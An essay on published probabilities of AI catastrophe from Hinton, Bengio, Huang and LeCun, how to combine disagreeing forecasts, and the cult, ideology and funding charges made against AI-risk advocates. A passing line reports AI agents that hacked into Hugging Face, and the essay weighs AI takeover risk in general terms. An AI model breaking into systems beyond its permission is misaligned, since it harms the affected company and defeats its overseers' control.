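| Hinton | 13 October 2026, *Guardian* | A serious risk, like a 10% chance that a bus will crash | AI takes over | None given |
| Hinton | November 2026, Channel 4 News | "a significant chance" | AI exterminates humanity | None given |
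| Bengio | July 2023, Australian ABC | "around, like, 20 percent" | "It turns out catastrophic" | Partly depends on human-level AI within 10 years |
| Bengio | October 2025, *Wall Street Journal* | Even 1% is "not acceptable" | Extinction or the loss of democracy | A limit, not an estimate |
| Bengio | January 2026, *Fortune* | More optimistic "by a big margin" | AI's biggest safety risks | No figure |

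Hinton at first refused to give a number. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes the exchange, in which he laughed and said the chance was somewhere between nought and 100 percent. Later that year he settled on 10%, with a condition about regulation that Wikipedia recorded in a note to its list of such estimates.

Bengio's only well-known figure is the 20% from 2023. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, quotes him as saying that he had spent weeks asking people to convince him not to worry. As part of his reasoning, he put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 50%, and the chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale at more than 50%. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else,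 perhaps the chance that such an attack would fail. These were rough estimates, but they are more useful than a total alone because critics can dispute each one.

Futurism's *Final Destination* quotes Bengio's later remark that a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Anyone who mistook this for an estimate would think he had lowered his from 20% to 1%. He did become more hopeful a few months later, when he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution. He would like that to be true, since the research is his own. He gave no new figure, so the public cannot tell whether his estimate is now 15% or 5%.

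### Which differences are contradictions

Two estimates contradict each other only if they concern the same event, over the same period and under the same conditions. Most of Hinton's estimates differ in at least one of these respects. In April 2025 he gave 10% to 20% as the chance that AI systems "will take over", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Four months earlier he had given the same range for extinction. A takeover might leave people alive, so extinction should be less likely than takeover unless Hinton thinks that takeover nearly always leads to extinction, or that people misusing AI could add enough extinction risk to make up the difference. He could also believe that the chance of takeover is 20% and the chance of extinction 10%, since both figures fall within the range. But he has not said so, and it is fair to criticise him for using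 one range for both.

The periods matter more than they may seem to. If the risk is the same every year, a yearly risk r produces a total risk over T years of

1 − (1 − r)^T

In late 2023, Hinton put the risk of extinction at 10% over 30 years, or about 0.35% a year. The figure he accepted on *Newsnight* in September 2026 was also 10%, but over ten years, which is about 1% a year and three times the earlier rate. Digital Watch attributes to him a figure of 20% over 20 years, which also comes to about 1% a year.

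Hinton has said openly that his dates have moved. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report of the *Newsnight* interview, says he once thought the disaster might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. He comes closest to a real inconsistency by keeping his figure at 10% despite this change. The figure could reasonably stay the same if it describes what happens once AI overtakes people, whenever that is. However, an earlier date also leaves less time for safety research, which should raise the figure unless something has offset it. Perhaps his hopes for AI with maternal instincts have done so, but he has not explained why the figure is unchanged.

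Hinton also said on *Newsnight* that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, and that it would be silly to say 1%. These remarks are compatible, since a person who cannot guess a stranger's weight to the nearest kilogram can still rule out five kilograms. But on CBS in 2025, Hinton went further, saying that the chance of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that "Pretty much all the experts can agree on that." Experts disagree even about that range. LeCun has put his p(doom) below 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his above 99%. Hinton may be right that 1% is too low, but he needs to argue for it rather than appeal to a consensus.

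The biggest gap in the table is between more than 50% and 10% to 20%, and Hinton gave both figures in the same answer in June 2024. He said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but that he did not say so because other people thought it was lower. After considering the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at 10% to 20%. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the higher figure, but labels it a personal estimate.

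Both figures can be sincere. A doctor may think that a scan shows cancer, then become less confident after learning that three good colleagues disagree, even without seeing anything new in the scan. Forecasters call the doctor's own reading an independent impression and the adjusted opinion an all-things-considered view. Hinton usually gives the public his adjusted view, which is lower than his independent impression, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to frighten people.

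The adjustment can still mislead listeners. Someone who hears 10% to 20% from Hinton and under 0.01% from LeCun may choose a figure between them. But Hinton has already lowered his figure to allow for colleagues who disagree, so this listener counts their disagreement twice. To combine the two scientists' judgements properly, she needs Hinton's own estimate from before the adjustment.

### How to combine estimates that disagree

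If one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% and another at 1%, the obvious way to combine the estimates is to average them, which gives 25.5%.

Another method uses odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, or 1, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

√(1 × 0.0101) ≈ 0.1005

Dividing 0.1005 by 1.1005 turns these odds back into a probability of about 9.1%.

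Simple averaging suits a listener who thinks that only one of the two experts understands the situation but cannot tell which. She considers it equally likely that the danger is 50% or 1%. The geometric mean is more suitable if she thinks that both experts have somewhat misjudged the strength of the evidence and that their errors may partly cancel.

The geometric mean also fits better with Bayes' theorem. Suppose both experts learn of new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each multiplies his odds by 3, and the geometric mean of their odds also triples. Their probabilities rise to 75% and 2.9%, which have a simple average of 39%. The odds corresponding to the simple average less than double, so it responds too weakly to evidence that both experts accept.

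But the geometric mean is very sensitive to extreme opinions, as the table shows for an expert at 50% and various colleagues.

| Colleague's estimate | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 1% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 25% | 0% |

If one colleague's estimate is zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others estimate, so people who use this method have to exclude zeros or replace them with small numbers.

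Hinton did not say how he combined his colleagues' opinions with his own, and he probably used no formula, but his public range of 10% to 20% is reasonable. If someone whose estimate is 50% takes a weighted geometric mean of his odds and those of a colleague at 1%, the result is 20% when the colleague's opinion gets 30% of the weight, and 10% when it gets 48%. Hinton's range is therefore about what he would reach by taking a sceptical colleague nearly as seriously as himself. A different method, or a more extreme colleague, would have produced a very different figure, so the range reflects his choices about whom to listen to as well as evidence about AI.

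### Huang's attack and Hinton's reply

Huang used to be less certain about the danger. TechSpot reported that in an earlier interview he declined to answer directly when asked about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI could destroy humanity, and said that nobody really knows how AI will affect people's lives. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that by July 2026 he was calling the end of humanity "complete nonsense". In September he told CBS News that AI had a 0% chance of ending the world by 2030.

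A few days later, on 23 September, the *New York Times* published his interview with Ezra Klein, who hosts a podcast for the paper. After a long discussion of the OpenAI agents that had hacked into Hugging Face, Klein asked about Hinton's estimate. Some of the apparent inconsistency in Hinton's figures comes from reporters paraphrasing him differently. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) described the estimate as a 10% to 20% chance of "societal collapse", *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) as a 10% chance of "societal destruction", and Constantin as a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

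Huang replied that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, citing the advice about radiologists as an example. He said that the 10% figure was "not grounded on science", and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He also called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and hurtful, because fear of AI could discourage young people from going to college and was hurting the industry.

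The radiology error may weaken Hinton's forecasts about jobs, but nobody can yet say that his estimate of the risk of extinction has failed. Even ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% over a decade gives survival a probability of 0.9, and someone who puts the risk at zero gives it a probability of 1, so survival would favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11.

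Huang is right that the 10% is not a scientific result. Axios had written two weeks earlier that there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds. Hinton himself had told CNN in August that estimates like his amounted to a "wild guess" because there was too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities, and he had used the same phrase on CBS in 2025. Hinton had never claimed that the figure was scientific, but Huang's criticism is still useful to an audience that may take any percentage from a Nobel laureate for a finding.

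The charge applies equally to Huang's own 0%. Zero is a much stronger claim than 10%, because odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio, so no evidence could change the mind of someone who really held that view. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that even the AI companies don't claim the risk is zero. Huang presumably meant the risk was too small to worry about.

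Huang's zero is also not directly comparable with Hinton's 10%, because it covers only the period to 2030. A 10% risk over ten years comes to a little over 3% by the start of 2030 if the yearly risk is constant, and to less if it rises as AI improves. The two men are therefore closer on the risk before 2030 than their figures suggest. They are further apart on the longer term, since Huang set no date when he called the end of humanity nonsense.

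Huang's claim that warnings do harm, like LeCun's about high-school students, is not evidence that the estimate is too high. The college example is also about a different warning, that AI will take young people's jobs. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*, notes that Huang was speaking as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN about risks to humanity. Huang has an interest in selling chips, so his view of what harms the industry needs as much checking as Hinton's view of what endangers the world.

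In the same interview, Huang conceded that if AI laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down." He also supported outside safety auditors and expected the computing power used to evaluate models to grow as much as tenfold. Klein mentioned a letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories, who said that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone. Huang rejected this, saying that nobody was forcing companies to release untested products. He and Hinton seem to agree that a laboratory that cannot control its systems should stop, but they disagree about whether any laboratory is in that position and whether it would stop without being forced to.

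Hinton answered in the *Guardian* on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that people would not get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he added, according to Constantin.

The bus comparison is a good answer to the complaint that Hinton's figure is imprecise, because a passenger who hears that the risk is somewhere between 5% and 20% will stay off the bus without waiting for a better estimate. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the figure has no scientific basis. The passenger has "been told" the risk, and a sensible passenger would ask who worked it out and how. A passenger also loses very little by refusing a bus, whereas giving up advanced AI could deprive people of new medicines, and one country that gave it up would still be exposed to AI built elsewhere.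 The comparison shows that a 10% risk would be intolerable on an ordinary journey, but Hinton needs his other arguments to show that the risk from AI is anywhere near 10%.

### What a probability without data can mean

Hinton's 10% can only be a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly he expects an AI catastrophe. It means roughly that he finds one as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten balls. A bus company can calculate its crash rate by dividing its crashes by its journeys, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, because it has never happened and nobody has a tested model of how it would happen.

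The probability a person assigns to extinction is better defined by what they would give up to prevent it than by the bets they would accept. Philosophers often use bets to define degrees of belief, but this works badly for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect. If Hinton would sacrifice as much to prevent an AI catastrophe as to prevent an equally terrible event with a known 10% probability, then his 10% estimate has a practical meaning.

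Degrees of belief can still be wrong in ways that others can check. They have to be consistent with each other, so it is a mistake to think that extinction by takeover is more likely than takeover. They should also be well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the things a person calls 10% likely happen. Nobody can check calibration on a single event, but forecasters can show it on many smaller questions.

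Ignorance alone does not lead to an estimate of 10%. Someone who knew nothing could divide the future into catastrophe and no catastrophe and give each a 50% chance, or list ten outcomes, one of them catastrophe, and give each a 10% chance. The result would depend on how she drew up the list. If Hinton's estimate is worth anything, it must therefore summarize his arguments, such as those about subgoals and about copies that share what they learn. Listeners who have heard the arguments should judge those, and treat the number mainly as a sign of how much weight he gives them.

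A "wild guess" is also a belief that should change easily. A person may give a 50% chance to heads on a coin that she has tested a thousand times, and also to the winner of a match between two teams she has never heard of. One piece of gossip about the teams should change her estimate for the match much more than another toss changes her estimate for the coin. Some researchers show this uncertainty by giving a range. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who said in 2011: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

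### Whether scientists should publish such numbers

Probability estimates can lose their uncertainty when they are repeated. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a 10% estimate inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety alarm. It compares this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The article followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose post about the danger drew more than 110 million views. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, an estimate that 凤凰网 misattributed to Coxon.

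Some of the people most worried about AI dislike these numbers too. *If Anyone Builds It* calls it defeatist to give a single probability, because the danger depends on what society does. One person may give a high figure because she thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and another because she thinks people could prevent it but won't. If the public mistakes the second view for the first, people may stop trying to prevent a catastrophe, and the estimate could help cause one. The book also complains that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures like baseball cards. It makes these objections in a footnote to a list of such figures, which suggests that the figures are hard to avoid.

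The main argument for stating probabilities as numbers is that words are vaguer. When Kennedy asked Hinton in November 2026 whether AI might really exterminate mankind, Hinton said there was "a significant chance". One listener could take this to mean 2% and another 40%, and neither could later show that Hinton had changed his mind. His critics can compare his statements only because he has usually been more exact.

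Regulators also need numbers, at least rough ones. Bengio considers a 1% risk of extinction unacceptable, and Russell demands that developers keep the risk below a set limit. Under either standard, somebody has to judge whether a system is too risky. The exact figure matters little if it is well above the limit. But if the true risk might be one in a billion, saying that extinction would be terrible isn't enough, since the same reasoning could rule out almost any new technology. Scientists who want strict rules have to argue that the risk is more than remote, and giving a probability makes that claim clear enough for others to dispute.

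The case for publishing a probability is stronger when the speaker says exactly what it refers to. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher who later ran safety work at a US government institute, gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of humanity building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in that time. His figures are as much guesses as Hinton's, but they clearly separate the deaths of most people from the wider failure.

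Hinton's 10% from 2023 came close to this standard, because it assumed that governments would not regulate AI strongly. He did not give a second figure that assumed strong regulation. Legislators would have learned more from both figures, because the difference between them would be his estimate of how much strong regulation would help.

### Whether the scientists are outliers

If most experts thought the danger negligible, Hinton's and Bengio's estimates would carry less weight, however carefully the two men stated them. Surveys offer some evidence of what experts think, though they differ in which events they cover and who responded.

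The most recent is a University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech survey of 272 AI experts from industry, academia, government and the wider community. The experts put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years at 10% or more (University of Queensland, 2026). That is a shorter period than Hinton or Bengio usually has in mind. But a catastrophe need not be an extinction, and the experts saw severe threats to national security, finance and information technology, so their figure may include disasters that nearly everyone would survive. The university describes them as experts on AI risk, and people who choose that subject probably worry more than other AI researchers do.

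Older surveys covered AI researchers more generally. In 2022, 48% of 738 respondents from two leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In a 2023 survey, researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large figures.

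By these standards, Hinton's public range of 10% to 20% and Bengio's 20% are above the typical answer but not unusual. Hinton's own impression of more than 50% is unusual, and so is LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%. Which of these two is further from the median of 5% depends on the measure. In percentage points, LeCun's estimate is about 5 below the median and Hinton's is more than 45 above it. In odds, Hinton's is more than 19 times the median and LeCun's is less than one five-hundredth of it. Odds are the better measure for very small risks, because the difference between one in 20 and one in 10,000 matters a great deal when everyone's life is at stake.

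The researchers who answered the 2022 and 2023 surveys had not yet seen AI agents attack another company or prove famous conjectures, and some would surely give different answers today. The surveys do show that estimates like Hinton's public ones were common among AI researchers when he began to warn, so a critic cannot dismiss his as an old man's eccentricity. But the respondents had no more data on AI catastrophes than Hinton did, so the estimates are still guesses, even though many researchers shared them.

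## How these charges differ from the cult and ideology charges against effective altruists

Hinton, Bengio and Russell mostly face charges about themselves as individuals, whereas critics accuse other researchers of largely taking their views from one movement. Critics have aimed that charge mainly at effective altruists and neighbouring communities. It also matters for Hinton's case, because researchers with estimates like his add to it only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. If hundreds of them had all taken the idea from one movement, their agreement would be little more evidence than one researcher's opinion.

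### Guilt, payment and a cult in one essay

The cult charge was in print before Hinton left Google. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (March 2023) describes a critic who placed the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a new-age cult and accused people worried about AI of inventing a religion to preserve the established order. The charge reached a much larger audience on 6 June, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World*. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington.

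Andreessen sorts the people who want AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after two groups from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists wanted the ban because they believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In AI, he says, the Baptists sincerely fear a catastrophe, while the Bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out competitors. He thinks the Bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, after which the largest banks grew larger.

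He then writes that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. His answer is that AI is mathematics and code and isn't alive, so it has no goals and can't want to kill anyone. That conclusion is hasty, since a chess program isn't alive either and still plays to win. He also asks what observation could prove the fear wrong, which is a fair question. But he soon returns to people's motives and suggests three.

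Andreessen suggests that some of the people who build AI and warn about it are boasting, because confessing guilt is a way of claiming credit. He says that professional AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers". He also says that concern about AI risk has become a cult that has drawn in industry experts and rich donors. The donor he names is Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in a fraud. The guilt and cult charges could both apply to Hinton. Andreessen says that some of the "true believers" are innovators of the technology, and that passage links to the *New York Times* report of Hinton's departure from Google.

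Andreessen offers thin evidence for all three charges. For guilt, he has only von Neumann's remark about Oppenheimer. For payment, he links to examples. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one link and found researchers already employed at Stanford who had reported many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern. They are a poor example of people paid to attack AI. For the cult, Andreessen says the truth is obvious to everyone in the San Francisco Bay Area and links to a personal account of life around two small organisations there. That account may be good evidence about those organisations, but it is not evidence of how a professor in Toronto or Montreal formed his views.

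Andreessen also supports the cult charge by quoting Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and inserting AI terms in brackets to show how well it fits. The description fits his own essay nearly as well, since he foresees a "material utopia", promises every child an infinitely patient tutor and calls the spread of AI a moral obligation. A true warning of a great danger would also match much of the description, so the match does little to distinguish a cult from a group of people who are right.

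Andreessen also treats the most extreme proposals as typical. He mentions military strikes on data centres, an idea that comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wants an international treaty to permit them. Jacobs objects that Yudkowsky is about as far from a typical critic of AI as anyone could be. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he agrees with Andreessen's conclusion, but he thinks the name-calling is no substitute for an argument.

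The payment charge applies to Andreessen as well. AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in, as Guzman (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the host, who largely shares Andreessen's view of AI, said he seldom interviews venture capitalists because they find it hard not to "talk one's book", or promote their own investments. Andreessen replied with a joke about the purity of the show's other guests. The implied point, that they have interests too, is reasonable, but it doesn't remove his own.

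### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more scholarly membership charge, from the opposite side of the argument about technology. In a 2024 paper they ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They answer that a bundle of seven ideologies drives the race, and name it TESCREAL after the initials:

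- transhumanism, the belief in using technology to enhance human abilities
- extropianism and cosmism, two closely related hopes of settling space and creating new kinds of minds
- singularitarianism, the expectation of superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- Rationalism, a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

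*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the critics' evidence, which comes from the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The critics argue that transhumanism grew out of eugenics and passed on a preoccupation with IQ and some of its discriminatory attitudes. They also find that several of the seven groups share members and the belief that AGI will bring either paradise or doom. Rich supporters have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

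Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on this history. They argue that engineers test a product against its intended use, so nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. Hinton, Bengio and Russell could accept that argument without changing their minds about extinction, and it supports their demand that developers prove safety before release.

The historical argument is a much weaker reason to doubt a warning. If transhumanism did come from eugenics, that could explain why certain people find certain futures attractive, and it would be a reason to examine their values. But the chance that developers will lose control of an AI system doesn't depend on what the first people to worry about it thought of IQ.

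The bundle also contains people who disagree completely about the danger. Gebru and Torres list Andreessen among its influential figures, which groups him with the people whose concern about AI risk he calls a cult. Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Andreessen and Yudkowsky do share some unspoken assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the whole future, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. The label is useful for noticing such assumptions, but it can't explain why someone warns of extinction, since it applies equally to people who think the warning is absurd.

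Brennan's main complaint is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. David Wood similarly objects in Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* that the label attributes the worst traits of some members to everyone. Brennan adds that the real dispute is factual, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." That is true of a 10% risk, which would alarm people of nearly any ethical outlook, but not of a one-in-a-billion risk, which only someone who gave enormous weight to future generations would make a priority.

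Other writers have taken the argument further. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the quarrel between researchers on AI ethics and those on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), reports that some critics use the ideology charge to dismiss the alignment researchers' whole agenda as morally and intellectually illegitimate. In Morris's view, technology elites have remade effective altruism as "a far-right cult in scientific clothing". *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, still relies on the same argument, but also takes from Ahmed and colleagues a more neutral description of AI safety researchers as a community with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funders. That description is easier to test than a claim about where the researchers' ideas came from, because grant records show who funded them.

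### Effective-altruist money in Washington

The best-documented membership charge concerns those grants. In a Politico investigation published on 13 October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it had effectively created the year before. The three senators leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

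The think tanks received far larger sums. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million in two grants to a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and $15.5 million to RAND in two months of 2023. That September, Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of the Georgetown centre testified to senators about AI's long-term risks at the same hearing. A senator could easily have counted them as two separate authorities without knowing that their institutions shared a large funder.

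Several people quoted by Bordelon saw a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained, "It's all kind of hidden." Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that suspicions of a financial motive were misguided and that the group also funded people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Horizon's director said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs. However, according to a 2022 document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, although it also valued ideological diversity.

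Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. This overstates the secrecy, since Horizon named its fellows and their placements on its website. Alstott did ask people to keep his draft proposal for AI licensing off the public internet, which RAND said was because it wasn't final.

The reporting shows that one funder had a great deal of influence over which experts Washington heard, but not that the experts said things they did not believe. A funder can mislead legislators about how common an opinion is without changing anyone's mind. If 20 of 100 researchers fear a catastrophe and a foundation pays for those 20 to work in Washington, legislators will hear 20 sincere warnings and may conclude that the field is unanimous. RAND's case is also a reason not to assume that grants determine conclusions. It took Open Philanthropy's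 money in 2023, and two years later its researchers published the extinction study that began as an attempt to show the threat was not real.

### One person or many

Andreessen's three motives make a useful comparison because he directs them at the same warnings.

| | Guilt or vanity | Payment | Cult or ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One person's reason for speaking | The independence of a person or a profession | The way a whole group came to its belief |
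| Evidence that would support it | Remorse that came before the belief in danger; exaggeration of the speaker's own role | Opinions that appeared after the money, or changed with the funder | Beliefs that spread by contact and not by evidence; punishment of dissenters |
| Reply open to the target | Give dates and reasons | Disclose the money; show that the opinion came first | Show a separate route to the belief |
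| People it discredits | One | Everyone who depends on the same funder | Every member |

The charges differ most in how the accused can reply. Hinton can answer the guilt charge by saying when he changed his mind and why, and others can compare his account with what he said at the time. A person accused of belonging to a cult is in a worse position, because a cult member would be expected to deny it too. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that people working on AGI may not notice how close they are to the ideologies. That may be true, but it lets critics assign membership from outside, and the person's own account can't settle whether they belong. Since the accused can do so little to rebut the charge, the critic should have to name a belief that the person holds only because the group does.

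Unlike a payment, membership also comes in degrees. "Member" can describe someone who attended one conference, accepted one argument or lived for ten years in a communal house. Torres was once a longtermist philosopher and left, which is evidence that people in these circles can change their minds.

### Five witnesses

A little arithmetic shows why a charge that covers a whole group can matter more than one about a single expert. Take the listener from the earlier example, who gives the danger a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and for whom an expert's warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If five experts warn independently, she multiplies by 3 five times:

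(1/19) × 3⁵ = 243/19

These odds correspond to a probability of about 93%. If a critic shows that one of the five would have warned whether or not there was danger, that expert's ratio falls to 1, but the other four still count.

| Independent warnings | Odds of danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 93% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 13.6% |
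| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |

Discrediting one expert leaves her probability at 81%. But if a critic shows that all five are repeating a single source, she has heard only one warning, and her probability should be 13.6%. To lower it that much with personal charges, the critic would have to discredit four experts one at a time.

Even a suspicion that the experts are copying one source greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. As before, each expert warns with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. Five independent experts would all warn with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, if the danger is real, and 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, if it is not. If one source speaks for all five, the figures are 60% and 20%. Suppose the listener begins with a 10% suspicion that there is only one source. For her, the probability that all five warn is 13.0% if the danger is real and 2.03% if it is not. The ratio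 is 6.4, so the five warnings raise her belief in the danger only to about 25%. Five independent experts would rarely all make the same mistake by chance, so if the danger is not real, copying is by far the most likely explanation for their agreement.

These figures illustrate the logic and do not measure anything about AI. Real scientists are only partly independent. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have known one another for decades, Bengio had read Russell's book, and Hinton's public estimate already allows for his colleagues' views. They have also all watched the same chatbots improve, so if that progress is misleading, it could mislead them all. But they are far from repeating a single source. Those who worry give different reasons, and LeCun, with the same background, reached the opposite view.

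The number of outsiders therefore matters a lot. If three of the five experts belong to one movement and repeat its view, while the other two reached theirs on their own, the listener has three independent warnings and should put the probability at 59%. This gives critics of effective altruism a strong incentive to argue that Hinton and Bengio are not really outsiders.

### LeCun's "apocalyptic cult"

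According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, LeCun had dismissed existential fears about AI as "preposterous" and compared them to an "apocalyptic cult". He had also argued publicly with Hinton and Bengio. Readers may infer from this that he thinks his old colleagues have joined the cult.

When the interviewer asked LeCun why he disagreed with them, however, he gave a technical explanation. He said that Hinton thinks language models are cleverer than LeCun does and is a little more optimistic about how they might lead to human-level AI, so Hinton suddenly realised that superintelligent machines were something to worry about. LeCun thinks Hinton is wrong to assume that a more intelligent entity would want to take over. He said that the desire to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are clever without having it.

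LeCun can make this argument against Hinton without mentioning anyone's friends. But it doesn't address part of Hinton's case, that a system with no desire to dominate could still seek control as a step towards some other goal. LeCun's proposed safeguard, building in objectives that the system cannot violate, is a better reply, though he admitted that designing them was still a problem.

LeCun's account of Hinton's change of mind is close to Hinton's own and does not attribute it to membership of any group. He does not withdraw the cult remark, but he names Yudkowsky as an example of what he finds preposterous. The remark is a smear if someone applies it to Hinton or Bengio, because it replaces a known explanation of their views with an unsupported one. In the same interview, LeCun openly said that working at Meta coloured his own opinion "to some extent". His later suggestion that Hinton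 should retire was personal and also unrelated to any group.

### The donors behind Russell's and Bengio's institutes

Russell's funding links to effective altruism give critics a stronger argument. Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch his Berkeley centre, and in 2021 it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Those two grants total $17.5 million, and there was another in 2019. Open Philanthropy also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote *Human Compatible*.

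In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, Open Philanthropy explained that it chose Russell because he appeared more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described him as an increasingly strong advocate of AI safety in the years before the centre opened. Open Philanthropy therefore funded him for views he already held. His other funding included about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

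But the grant did bring that opinion more attention. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other likely donor. Without the movement's money there might have been no centre, fewer students working on the subject and less publicity for his book. The centre's staff and Open Philanthropy's other grantees share a funder, so a listener should not treat them as unconnected witnesses, but this does not affect Russell's own testimony from 2014.

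Hinton has no comparable institute to fund. His clearest connection to effective altruism is that he signed the 2023 extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety organised. Bordelon reported that the centre had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy late in 2022. The grant helped support the centre and may have influenced the statement's wording, but it cannot account for Hinton's opinion, which he had been giving to newspapers for weeks before the statement appeared.

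Bengio's case is more mixed. Waters (2025) reported in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* that LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors that included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Gebru and Torres name Tallinn as one of the rich men behind the TESCREAL bundle. A later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to more than $35 million, according to LawZero. Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million, several times that total, so donors linked to effective altruism now supply a minor part of the money.

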